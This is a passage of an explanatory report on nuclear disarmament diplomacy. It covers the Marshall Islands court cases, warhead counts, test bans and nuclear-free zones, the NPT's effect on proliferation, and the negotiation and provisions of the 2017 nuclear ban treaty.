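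The majority said that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or must have known, before the case began that the other state opposed its conduct. The Marshall Islands pointed to a speech it had made at a meeting in Mexico in February 2014, accusing states with nuclear arsenals of failing to meet their legal obligations. The judges found the speech too general because it did not identify what each government had done wrong. Britain had not attended the meeting.

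The dissenting judges thought this test was new and unnecessarily strict. James Crawford of Australia argued that governments had openly disagreed about disarmament for decades and that the Marshall Islands had clearly taken a side. In earlier cases the Court had considered what the parties said after proceedings began, and here the three governments had denied the accusation in court. A letter beforehand would probably have told them nothing more than the lawsuit did.

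All six judges from nuclear-armed countries voted for the British objection. Judges do not represent their governments, and these six may have voted as they did because they took a narrow view of the Court's role. Still, the vote did little to persuade non-nuclear states that they could escape in court the inequality they faced elsewhere.

A suit against the United States in its own courts also failed. In 2017 an appeals court in California ruled that judges could not enforce Article VI and that decisions about nuclear negotiations belonged to the political branches of government.

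In theory the Marshall Islands could have sent Britain a formal complaint, waited for a reply and filed its case again. But in February 2017 Britain stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about nuclear weapons and disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part in the case.

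## What happened to arsenals, tests and nuclear-free zones

Non-nuclear states won promises at review conferences and a favourable court opinion, but there is little evidence that they caused any nuclear power to scrap warheads. They more plausibly changed where the nuclear powers test their weapons, station them and send them by sea. They also benefited considerably from one another's restraint.

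### Warhead numbers since 1968

A count of warheads depends on whether it includes retired ones. Stockpiled warheads are in military custody and available for use. Retired warheads are intact but waiting to be dismantled. A country can therefore reduce its total for years by dismantling retired warheads while the number it could use goes up.

| Year | Stockpiled | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
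| 1968, when the NPT opened for signature | Not separated | Not separated | About 39,000 |
| 1986, the peak | About 65,000 | About 5,000 | About 70,000 |
| 1995, when the NPT became permanent | 25,000 to 29,000 | 11,000 to 15,000 | About 40,000 |
| 2017 | About 9,300 | About 5,600 | About 14,900 |
| January 2026 | About 9,750 | About 2,450 | About 12,200 |

The first three totals come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a campaign group's copy of estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, and cover only the five nuclear-weapon states. CSIS's *Global Nuclear Warhead Totals* gives the stockpiles for 1986 and 2017, and SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2017) gives the 2017 total. The split between stockpiled and retired warheads is least certain for 1995. Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates about 11,400 retired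 Russian warheads and 3,600 retired American ones, but the American total for that year may already exclude retired warheads.

The latest figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Federation of American Scientists publishes the same total, but the two counts are not independent because the same two researchers lead both. Most nuclear-armed states reveal almost nothing about their stockpiles.

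In the 18 years after the NPT opened for signature, the world total of nuclear warheads rose by about 80 per cent. The American arsenal shrank slightly in that time, while the Soviet one grew to nearly five times its earlier size. The world total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, but the number of stockpiled warheads has increased since 2017. Kristensen and Korda's stockpile estimate for January 2026 is about 130 higher than their estimate for a year earlier, partly because they reassessed Russia's forces.

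### Why the arsenals shrank

The large cuts followed the end of the Cold War. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 1991 they signed START, which limited each side's long-range forces to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

The quickest cuts were made without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas army bases and remove them from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and US officials worried about who would control thousands of small, portable weapons if the Soviet Union broke up.

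The treaties explain less of the decline in nuclear arsenals than governments often suggest. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms control agreements have traditionally not required states to destroy warheads and have not covered short-range or stored weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) write in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that officials often credit current or recent agreements for the reduction, although most of it happened in the 1990s.

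The timing does not suggest that the NPT was the main cause either. The total fell by a further 25,000 in the 22 years after 1995, when the non-nuclear states gave up their vote on extending the treaty. The cuts should have slowed then if the approaching vote had been driving them. The two superpowers wanted reductions from each other and could no longer justify the expense of arsenals built for a war that neither expected.

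The best evidence of outside pressure comes from West Germany, an umbrella state with American missiles on its soil. In 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to give up 72 ageing West German missiles that carried American-controlled warheads, which removed an obstacle to that year's INF Treaty. Two years later his government resisted a replacement for Lance, a missile whose range was so short that it would mostly have hit targets in the two Germanies. NATO postponed the decision, and Bush cancelled the new missile in 1990. The United States could hardly have deployed it without West German consent. But communist rule was collapsing in Eastern Europe, so the missile was losing its purpose anyway.

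Britain and France reduced their arsenals unilaterally. Kristensen and Norris estimate that Britain cut its warheads from a peak of about 500 in the 1970s to 225, and France from 540 in 1992 to about 300. Since neither was bargaining with Moscow over these cuts, NPT commitments may have counted for more in their decisions. But like the United States, both had lost their main enemy, and both have now changed course.

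### The end of New START and the new build-ups

Non-nuclear states had no vote on the terms or the fate of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Its expiry ended the official declarations that outsiders had used to check their estimates of the two arsenals.

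Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening their arsenals in 2025. China's stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year, and it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 in 2021. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add to its arsenal of 290 warheads, according to The Korea Herald. France has also stopped publishing the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues think India, Pakistan and North Korea are also adding warheads.

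The United States and Russia are replacing almost every part of their nuclear forces, but both have had delays. America's new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81 per cent more than planned. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests. Kristensen and Korda attribute Russia's delays partly to Western economic sanctions. Many of the governments that imposed those sanctions have no nuclear weapons, so these delays may be among the larger effects non-nuclear states have had on a nuclear arsenal in recent years. They imposed the sanctions because of Ukraine, not to promote disarmament.

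### Stopping nuclear tests

Non-nuclear states have campaigned against nuclear tests since 1954, when India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt. Earlier that year, an American test in the Marshall Islands had contaminated islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Giovannini describes how opposition to testing became part of the struggle against colonialism, because the nuclear powers tested so many of their bombs in territories they ruled.

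The first result was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They moved their tests underground, and most American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty. The treaty reduced the fallout reaching other countries, but the three powers kept developing weapons.

France had not joined that treaty and was testing in the atmosphere over its Polynesian territories. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice, complaining of fallout on their territory. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. In June the Court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the case continued. France tested that summer anyway, and New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister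 aboard towards the test area.

In 1974 the French government said publicly that it would be ready to test underground once that summer's series was over. In December the Court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France and that there was therefore nothing left to decide. It did not rule on whether the tests had been unlawful.

The applicants got what they had mainly asked for, and France kept its weapons programme. The lawsuit probably made the announcement more formal and harder to reverse. It may not have caused the change, since French engineers had already been preparing for underground tests and the other Western powers had moved their tests underground a decade earlier. France went on testing under the atolls. When it announced a new series in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, but the judges refused because the old judgment dealt only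 with atmospheric tests. Protests and consumer boycotts were widespread, and President Jacques Chirac stopped after six of the eight tests he had planned.

Non-nuclear states also tried to extend the 1963 treaty to underground tests. A third of its parties could demand a conference on amending it, and a group led by Mexico and Indonesia obtained one in January 1991. Any amendment needed the consent of the three original nuclear parties. The United States and Britain opposed this one, and it failed.

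Politics inside the nuclear powers finally stopped most testing. The Soviet Union held 456 tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic. After a mass protest movement began there in 1989, Moscow cancelled many planned explosions, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991. The United States Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and Britain, which used the American site in Nevada, had to stop as well. France and China held their last tests in 1996.

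The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the NPT's parties had promised in 1995 to complete, was supposed to make this permanent. The negotiations in Geneva required consensus, which allowed India to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, where states could vote, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to three. This is a good example of a non-nuclear majority getting past one state's objection when the leading nuclear powers already supported the text.

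The same majority cannot bring the treaty into force, because that requires ratification by 44 specific states and nine of those ratifications are missing. Seven of the nine states have nuclear weapons, but Egypt and Iran do not, so non-nuclear states are responsible for part of the delay. The treaty's monitoring network still operates. It has around 300 stations and laboratories, many of them in non-nuclear states, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

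The moratorium came under strain in late 2025. On 30 October President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In April 2026 The Korea Herald reported that Trump still intended to test and was accusing other countries of testing secretly.

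Non-nuclear states could condemn a new American test, but they have no obvious way to prevent one. A stronger restraint is that China would have more to learn than the United States if testing resumed, because it has conducted fewer than fifty tests and the United States more than a thousand.

### What the nuclear powers promised Latin America

A nuclear-free zone is a region whose states agree by treaty not to make or host nuclear weapons. Latin American states created the first one in an inhabited region in 1967 with the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Nuclear powers cannot join the treaty, but they can join its second protocol, in which they promise to respect the zone, not to help anyone break its rules, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

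American files show that Washington accepted because the zone's members were offering something it wanted. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson) to the Deputy Secretary*, Elliot Richardson asked the Pentagon in 1970 to support ratification. His main security argument was that Latin American governments would keep out the kind of weapons the Soviet Union had placed in Cuba in 1962.

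The United States gave up little by promising not to use nuclear weapons against members of the treaty. Richardson's background paper said it was hard to imagine the United States wanting to threaten a Latin American country that kept to the treaty. American officials still wrote in an exception. If a member attacked with the help of a nuclear power, the United States would consider the attack incompatible with the member's obligations and would no longer consider itself bound by the promise.

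The United States was more careful about its ships and aircraft. Argentina wanted the treaty to ban the transit of nuclear weapons through the region, but the American ambassador told the negotiators that his government expected the treaty not to limit transit, and they rejected Argentina's proposal. Each member kept the right to admit or refuse a visiting ship. In 1969 Mexico sent the United States a note asking for an assurance that American ships and aircraft visiting Mexico would not carry nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed that the United States would not answer the note. It would keep requesting permission for some 60 port visits a year, and Mexico would grant it.

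The paper also contains unusually direct evidence that political pressure worked. It warned that if the United States did not ratify that year, the zone's members would introduce a General Assembly resolution criticising it. Britain had already ratified, so the United States would look bad by comparison. If the United States did ratify, the criticism would fall on the Soviet Union. A critical resolution would not have made Washington give up anything it valued, but ratifying required it to give up little. The United States ratified the protocol in 1971, and by 1979 all five nuclear-weapon states had done so.

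Later zones cover the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. The nuclear powers have been more reluctant to accept zones that would restrict them more. The Southeast Asian treaty of 1995 includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, waters that reach up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign navies use these waters constantly, and for decades no nuclear power signed the treaty's protocol. In the South Pacific, the United States, Britain and France signed only in March 1996, two months after the last French test there. The United States has still not ratified that protocol, or the ones for Africa and Central Asia.

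### New Zealand closes its ports

Early in 1985 New Zealand took a step Mexico had avoided and turned away an American warship, the destroyer *Buchanan*. David Lange's Labour Party had won the July 1984 election after promising to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country. The *Buchanan* ran on ordinary fuel and may well have carried no nuclear weapons, but the United States would neither confirm nor deny whether any of its ships carried them, and Lange would not let the ship in on trust.

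New Zealand was allied with the United States and Australia under the ANZUS treaty of 1951. The United States cancelled joint exercises, reduced the intelligence it shared, and in 1986 suspended its security commitment to New Zealand, but it did not impose trade sanctions. American officials worried less about New Zealand's harbours than about Australia, Japan or European allies making the same demand. New Zealand's parliament passed the ban into law in 1987.

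This policy was less risky for New Zealand than it would have been for most allies, because New Zealand had no hostile neighbour and Australia remained its ally. Japan officially had a similar policy, but it relied on American protection against the Soviet Union and China. Japanese governments quietly tolerated visits by American ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons, as an official panel acknowledged in 2010.

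New Zealand's ban did not change the American arsenal. In 1991 Bush decided to take short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships, which removed much of the practical dispute, but he did so because of the Soviet Union. Relations gradually recovered, and in 2016 a destroyer made the first visit to New Zealand by an American warship in 33 years. The law is still in force, so New Zealand has kept its policy in its own ports, though it spent a long period outside the alliance as a result.

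### Territory and cheap requests

| Case | What the non-nuclear side controlled | What it obtained | What the nuclear power kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1989–90 | Missile bases | No replacement for Lance | Nuclear bombs on German soil |
| Australia and New Zealand against France, 1973–74 | Nothing France needed | No more French tests in the atmosphere | Underground tests until 1996 |
| Kazakhstan, 1989–91 | A test site | Its closure | Another test site in the Russian Arctic |
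| Latin America, from 1967 | Territory where a rival might place weapons | No deployment, and a qualified promise not to attack | Transit and port visits |
| New Zealand, from 1984 | Harbours | No nuclear ships | Access to most allies' ports |

In four of these cases, the weaker side controlled a place that the nuclear power wanted to use or deny to a rival. It could refuse access without the nuclear power's agreement or a majority at a conference. In the French case, the applicants had no such control, but they asked for a concession that France was nearly ready to make.

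These requests were also limited, and the nuclear power always had an alternative, such as testing underground, using another harbour or putting the weapon somewhere else. If many governments had closed their ports at once, the United States would have had a much bigger problem, which explains why it punished one small ally so firmly. Access to foreign territory matters less for the most important weapons, since intercontinental missiles and missile submarines can operate without foreign bases. That helps explain why control over territory has affected where weapons are deployed more than how many exist.

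### Fewer nuclear neighbours

The largest benefit non-nuclear states got from the NPT was that most other non-nuclear states also went without nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Six countries, counting Israel, had built them by the end of 1967. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so since, and South Africa gave its weapons up.

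The treaty does not account for the whole difference between the number of nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine. Forecasters at the time tended to assume that any country able to build the bomb would build it, but many such countries never wanted to. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary but doesn't stop anyone determined to cross it. He thinks alliances, export controls, sanctions, the threat of force and a growing norm against having the bomb also helped limit its spread.

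Individual cases support this broader explanation. In the 1970s American pressure did more than the NPT to stop secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, both of which depended on the United States for protection. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites in 1991, years before either joined the NPT. Iraq and Libya had secret weapons programmes while they were NPT members.

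States that did not want the bomb had the least reason to stay out of the NPT, so comparing members with non-members cannot show whether the treaty had an effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how inclined each state was to join arms control treaties in general. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence that the treaty had an effect, though a statistical model cannot fully capture what a government privately intended.

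The treaty also made the other tools work better. Suppliers could make its inspections a condition of their exports, and other governments could cite breaches of its rules when they imposed sanctions. By joining a regional zone, a country could also show its neighbours that it was not seeking the bomb and expect the same from them. The NPT very probably reduced the number of nuclear-armed states, but nobody can say with much confidence by how many.

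The benefit has been uneven. Mexico and Chile are in a region where no country has nuclear weapons, while South Korea and Japan are near North Korea, which was once an NPT member and has since built about 60 warheads, according to an estimate by Kristensen and colleagues.

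## How the ban treaty was negotiated and what it prohibits

Non-nuclear states had tried at review conferences and in court to make the nuclear powers disarm. They then negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons without waiting for any nuclear-armed state to join. They hoped that a legal prohibition would make the weapons harder to defend in public and eventually harder to keep.

Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, a history of disarmament diplomacy, places this change in a pattern of three periods (1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17) in which non-nuclear states lost faith in the nuclear order and responded by creating new disarmament meetings and institutions. The first two rounds gave these states some recognition as equals, which in his view restored their confidence in the system and so helped preserve the inequality they were protesting against. He also says that no state has ever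 dismantled a warhead as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. The third round ended in a treaty that rejects the distinction between nuclear haves and have-nots, and he thought this might break the cycle. He made this forecast only five months after the treaty was adopted.

Governments took a long time to try banning nuclear weapons, partly because a ban seems pointless if no state that has them signs it. The General Assembly had voted every year since 1996 for a convention to eliminate the weapons. Such a convention would need timetables, inspectors and a plan for each arsenal, which nobody could negotiate without the nuclear-armed states. A ban could be much shorter and leave most of these details for later.

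### The landmine and cluster-munition treaties

Campaigners had seen the method work on other weapons. In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict anti-personnel landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on rules that many governments and aid groups thought far too weak. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea, and withdrew when it could not get them.

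Norway repeated the process with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Talks in the consensus forum stalled in late 2006, and a few months later Norway invited interested governments to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

Supporters of a nuclear ban point out that the landmine treaty affected governments that had not joined it. The United States exported no anti-personnel mines and used almost none for about thirty years, until it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. But its export halt began in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused all of this restraint.

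A larger weakness in the comparison is that no nuclear-armed government believes it can manage without its nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Germany and many other states that owned landmines joined the landmine treaty and destroyed their stocks because their armies could manage without them. Even the landmine ban has lost support when governments felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving it.

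### Three conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do

The parties to the NPT gave the campaign its starting point in 2010, when they expressed concern in their final document at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Switzerland had pushed for the sentence. Sixteen governments issued a joint statement on the subject in 2012, and 159 had supported a similar statement by 2015.

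Norway held the first humanitarian conference in Oslo in March 2013, with 127 states present. Doctors, relief agencies and scientists described what would follow a single nuclear explosion over a city. The conference's main conclusion was that no state or international body could give adequate help in the immediate aftermath, and that it might not be possible to build the capacity to do so. The five nuclear-weapon states jointly stayed away, calling the meeting a distraction from existing disarmament work, but India and Pakistan attended.

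Mexico hosted the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and 146 states attended. The Marshall Islands later relied in court on the speech it made there against the nuclear powers. In his closing summary, the Mexican chairman, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, went well beyond the medical evidence. He observed that states had outlawed other weapons before eliminating them and called for a diplomatic process towards a binding agreement. Several umbrella states complained that he did not speak for them, but they could not block the summary because he issued it on his own responsibility.

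The third conference, in Vienna that December, drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain for the first time. The programme had grown to cover accidents, mistaken launches and the state of the law. The American delegate said his government would not support a ban or a fixed timetable for elimination.

The three conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna did more to establish who had a right to discuss nuclear war than to show that it would be terrible, which was already clear. In 2013 the physician Ira Helfand estimated that even a limited war between India and Pakistan could put two billion people at risk of famine, because smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and damage harvests. If so, governments in Africa and Latin America have a direct interest in nuclear arsenals, even those that would never be aimed at their countries. The conferences also gave relief workers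 and survivors more authority than they have when diplomats discuss deterrence, where the states that practise it are the experts.

Norway, a NATO member protected by American nuclear weapons, began this process. It pulled back after its government changed in October 2013, and countries outside the alliance, especially Austria and Mexico, took over.

### The Humanitarian Pledge and the working group

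At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already prohibited biological and chemical weapons, but the World Court had found in 1996 that nothing comprehensively banned nuclear ones. Austria invited other states to join what became the Humanitarian Pledge. By the end of the NPT review conference in May 2015, 107 states had joined, and the number later reached 127. Umbrella states answered that there was no gap, since Article VI already provided for disarmament.

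The pledge committed governments to pursue "effective measures", a phrase from Article VI. Because that article binds every party, non-nuclear states could now argue that they were meeting their own obligations under it. The pledge did not mention a ban treaty, so governments could sign it without deciding what would fill the gap.

In December 2015 the General Assembly created a working group to discuss legal measures for a world without nuclear weapons. It met in Geneva during 2016, chaired by Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand. The Assembly's rules applied, so the group could vote. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, leaving their allies to argue against a ban.

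Some delegations still wanted a full convention with a timetable for elimination. The umbrella states proposed a "progressive approach" of smaller steps that the nuclear powers could accept, such as the test ban and an end to the production of fissile material. But governments had been promising those two steps since 1995. A group of states from nuclear-free zones, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Zambia, proposed opening negotiations on a prohibition in 2017, whether or not the nuclear powers took part.

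On the last day, 19 August, delegates seemed ready to accept a compromise report that recorded both positions. Australia then demanded a vote. This backfired, because the majority strengthened the recommendation for talks before passing the report by a wide margin.

| Decision | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly creates the working group | 7 December 2015 | 138 | 12 | 34 |
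| General Assembly endorses the Humanitarian Pledge | 7 December 2015 | 139 | 29 | 17 |
| Working group recommends talks in 2017 | 19 August 2016 | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| The Assembly's disarmament committee approves the talks | 27 October 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| General Assembly gives the mandate, resolution 71/258 | 23 December 2016 | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| Conference adopts the treaty | 7 July 2017 | 122 | 1 | 1 |

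### Why the choice of forum mattered

The ban's supporters would have lost at every stage in a forum that required consensus. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the usual place for negotiating such treaties, has 65 members and had produced no treaty since the test ban of 1996. A single member can stop it from agreeing on a programme of work, and a single member can also block agreement at NPT review conferences. The General Assembly decides by vote, and the nuclear powers have nine of its 193 votes, or about 40 if all their allies join them.

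The General Assembly had always had the power to call a treaty conference, but non-nuclear states rarely thought of using it against the nuclear powers because they assumed that disarmament required those powers' consent. Disarmament did require it, but a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons needed only enough willing states. Because the text could be adopted by majority vote, the nuclear powers could not veto it, though each could still refuse to sign.

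Umbrella states objected to negotiating without the nuclear-armed states. They argued that nobody in the room could trade away a warhead, and that the negotiators would have little reason to write rules a nuclear-armed state could accept. Supporters replied that including the nuclear-armed states had produced decades of promises and very little negotiation. Both points are fair, and they explain why the treaty states its prohibitions in full but leaves the dismantling of arsenals mostly to later agreement.

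### The American paper of October 2016

Ten days before the committee vote, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper on the defence consequences of a ban. In it, the United States urged them to vote against the talks rather than abstain, and to stay out of the talks if they began anyway.

American officials argued in the paper that the ban's purpose was to delegitimise nuclear deterrence, on which the allies' security depended. They listed the kinds of cooperation that a treaty could obstruct, including joint nuclear planning and training, ship visits, and flights through allied airspace. They also warned that a ban could affect states that never joined it, possibly before it entered into force.

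Every NATO member except the Netherlands, which abstained, voted against the talks. So did Japan, which had abstained on the working group's report in August. The timing suggests that the American request may have influenced Japan, although its government said it opposed the talks because they would deepen the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Most of the other allies had opposed the ban for months and needed little persuading.

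The nuclear-armed states split in the October vote. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted no, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea voted in favour but then took no part in the talks.

Campaigners have quoted the American paper ever since as proof that the treaty could do more than its critics admit. The paper is decent evidence that American officials worried about their allies, since they wrote it for other governments and did not expect it to become public. But they were also trying to win a vote, and calling the ban harmless would have given allies no reason to oppose it. The paper's list of dangers is therefore probably closer to a worst case than to a prediction.

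### The talks of 2017

The conference met in New York for a week in March 2017 and for about three weeks in June and July, with Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presiding. More than 120 states took part. On the opening day Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, stood outside the hall with representatives of about twenty allies to explain their boycott. She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban.

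The delegates had no nuclear power to accommodate, but they disagreed about how far to go. The first draft, in May, did not prohibit threatening to use nuclear weapons. Some delegations thought the ban on use and the UN Charter's rule against threats were enough. Indonesia, South Africa and others wanted an explicit prohibition because deterrence depends on a standing threat, and they prevailed. Some states also wanted to ban the transit of another country's nuclear weapons through national waters or airspace, but they failed. Latin American negotiators had given up the same demand in the 1960s. A proposal to explicitly ban financing nuclear weapons also failed.

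The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, after its parliament pressed the government to go. On 7 July it asked for a vote and voted against the treaty, saying the text conflicted with its NATO commitments and lacked adequate verification measures. Singapore abstained. Egeland describes diplomats cheering and jumping up and down behind their desks.

The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. As a legal precaution, they added that the treaty did not reflect customary international law and would not help to create any. A widely accepted rule can eventually bind even states that have signed nothing, but a state that objects clearly from the start can usually exempt itself. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the fifty ratifications it needed to enter into force, the United States wrote to governments that had joined,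 asking them to withdraw. None did, and Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification that month.

### The prohibitions

Article 1 lists what a member may "never under any circumstances" do. Its bans on making, owning and transferring nuclear weapons add little for non-nuclear members of the NPT, which had already accepted most of those duties. Their new obligations come mainly from three other parts of the article.

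The ban on using or threatening to use nuclear weapons makes a policy of deterrence unlawful for any member. The ban has no exception for extreme self-defence, a case the World Court had been unable to decide.

Members also may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. This rule causes the most difficulty for umbrella states. A government that helps plan nuclear strikes, or adopts a defence strategy asking its ally to keep nuclear weapons ready on its behalf, would very likely be in breach. Most lawyers who support the treaty think it still allows a military alliance with a nuclear power. New Zealand, Thailand and the Philippines are members and have defence ties with the United States, and Kazakhstan, also a member, is in a military alliance with Russia. But the ban treaty has no article expressly permitting joint operations with states outside it, which the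 cluster-munition treaty included to reassure allies.

Finally, a member may not allow anyone to station nuclear weapons on its territory. This settles the old NPT dispute over nuclear sharing for the treaty's members. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which Egeland names as hosts of US bombs, would have to return them to the United States if they joined.

The treaty permits no reservations. Its withdrawal clause, whose wording comes largely from the NPT, lets a member leave on twelve months' notice by citing extraordinary events, but the member remains bound if it is involved in an armed conflict when the notice expires. Two-thirds of the members can adopt an amendment, so no small group has the veto that Article VIII of the NPT gives the nuclear powers.

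The treaty's prohibitions bind only states that have joined it. The United States and Germany have not, so the treaty does not bar the United States from keeping its nuclear weapons or Germany from hosting some of them.

### Two ways for a nuclear-armed state to join

Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state disarm before or after it joins the treaty. It could destroy its weapons first, as South Africa did before it joined the NPT, and then cooperate with an international authority that would verify the result. If it joined while still armed, it would have to take its weapons off operational status at once, submit within sixty days a plan for destroying them, and carry out the plan by a deadline that the members set.

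At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the treaty's members set a ten-year deadline for destroying nuclear weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years. They gave states that host foreign weapons ninety days to have them removed. According to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies briefing book, a state with weapons to remove or destroy must report on its progress at every meeting until it has finished.

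The treaty's weak point is the authority that would verify disarmament. Members must designate one, but the treaty specifies little about its powers or methods. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a Japanese campaigner's guide to the treaty's first review conference, lists the institutions and technology for verification among the questions that members were still discussing. Critics object that the treaty abolishes nuclear weapons without a way to check that they are gone. Supporters answer that a verification system has to fit a particular arsenal, and that the arsenal's owner would have to help design it. Either way, the first nuclear power to apply to join would face a long negotiation about inspection before it dismantled anything.

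Joining alone would also be very unattractive. Under the second route, Pakistan would have to take its weapons off operational status as soon as the treaty bound it, while India could keep its own ready. The treaty has no mechanism for rivals to disarm in step, though they could negotiate one and join together.

### Help for victims and the duty to recruit

Article 6 requires each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation and economic help to people under its jurisdiction who were harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. Negotiators gave the first responsibility to the country where the damage occurred, partly because a victim's own government is the one able to reach them. As a result, Kazakhstan and Kiribati have duties arising from Soviet, British and American nuclear tests.

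Article 7 shares some of the burden by requiring members to help if they are in a position to do so. Any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons also has a responsibility to assist, but no such state has joined, so this duty currently applies to no one. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* reports that Kazakhstan and Kiribati are working to set up an international trust fund. Some help comes from outside the treaty. In December 2026 the ICAN website, run by the coalition of campaign groups that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, reported a vote in the French National Assembly to expand support for survivors of France's tests in Algeria and Polynesia.

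Article 12 requires members to encourage other states to join, with the goal of bringing in every country. A member that is friendly with an umbrella state is therefore supposed to raise the subject, even when both governments would rather avoid it.

### Why the treaty protects nuclear energy

The treaty's preamble affirms the parties' "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, repeating the promise in Article IV of the NPT. Many anti-nuclear campaigners disliked this because they had built their case on the harm radiation does to people and land, and because reactors and enrichment plants can help a state develop a bomb. At the members' first meeting in 2022, the Manhattan Project for a Nuclear-Free World, a campaign group, proposed deleting the passage, and several states supported the proposal.

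*Accommodating Nutopia* (Futter and Samuel, 2023) divides the treaty's supporters into three groups by what they wanted besides disarmament. The first is neutral countries that are outside any nuclear-free zone and whose regions contain nuclear weapons. The second is states that suffered from nuclear tests and want redress. The third, by far the largest, is Non-Aligned states that oppose nuclear weapons but hope nuclear technology will help them develop. The scholar Columba Peoples coined the term "Nutopia" for this combination of fear of nuclear weapons and faith in nuclear energy.

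The attitude dates from the beginnings of the Non-Aligned Movement. In 1955 Asian and African governments meeting in Bandung declared nuclear energy particularly significant for their countries and urged the speedy creation of the IAEA. Their communiqué did not mention non-proliferation. For many of these governments, rules against the spread of nuclear weapons have always carried a risk that suppliers will use them to refuse technology. A new treaty that left out peaceful use, or discouraged it, would have looked like a further restriction on the countries that had already accepted the most.

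The same concern shaped the inspection rules. Sweden and Switzerland wanted the treaty to require the IAEA's stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Many developing states refused to take on more obligations under a disarmament treaty while the nuclear powers had none. Article 3 instead requires members to keep whatever safeguards they already have and sets the older, standard agreement as the minimum. Futter and Samuel argue that without the energy clause, or with tougher inspections, many Non-Aligned states would not have signed and the treaty would have struggled to reach the fifty members it needed.

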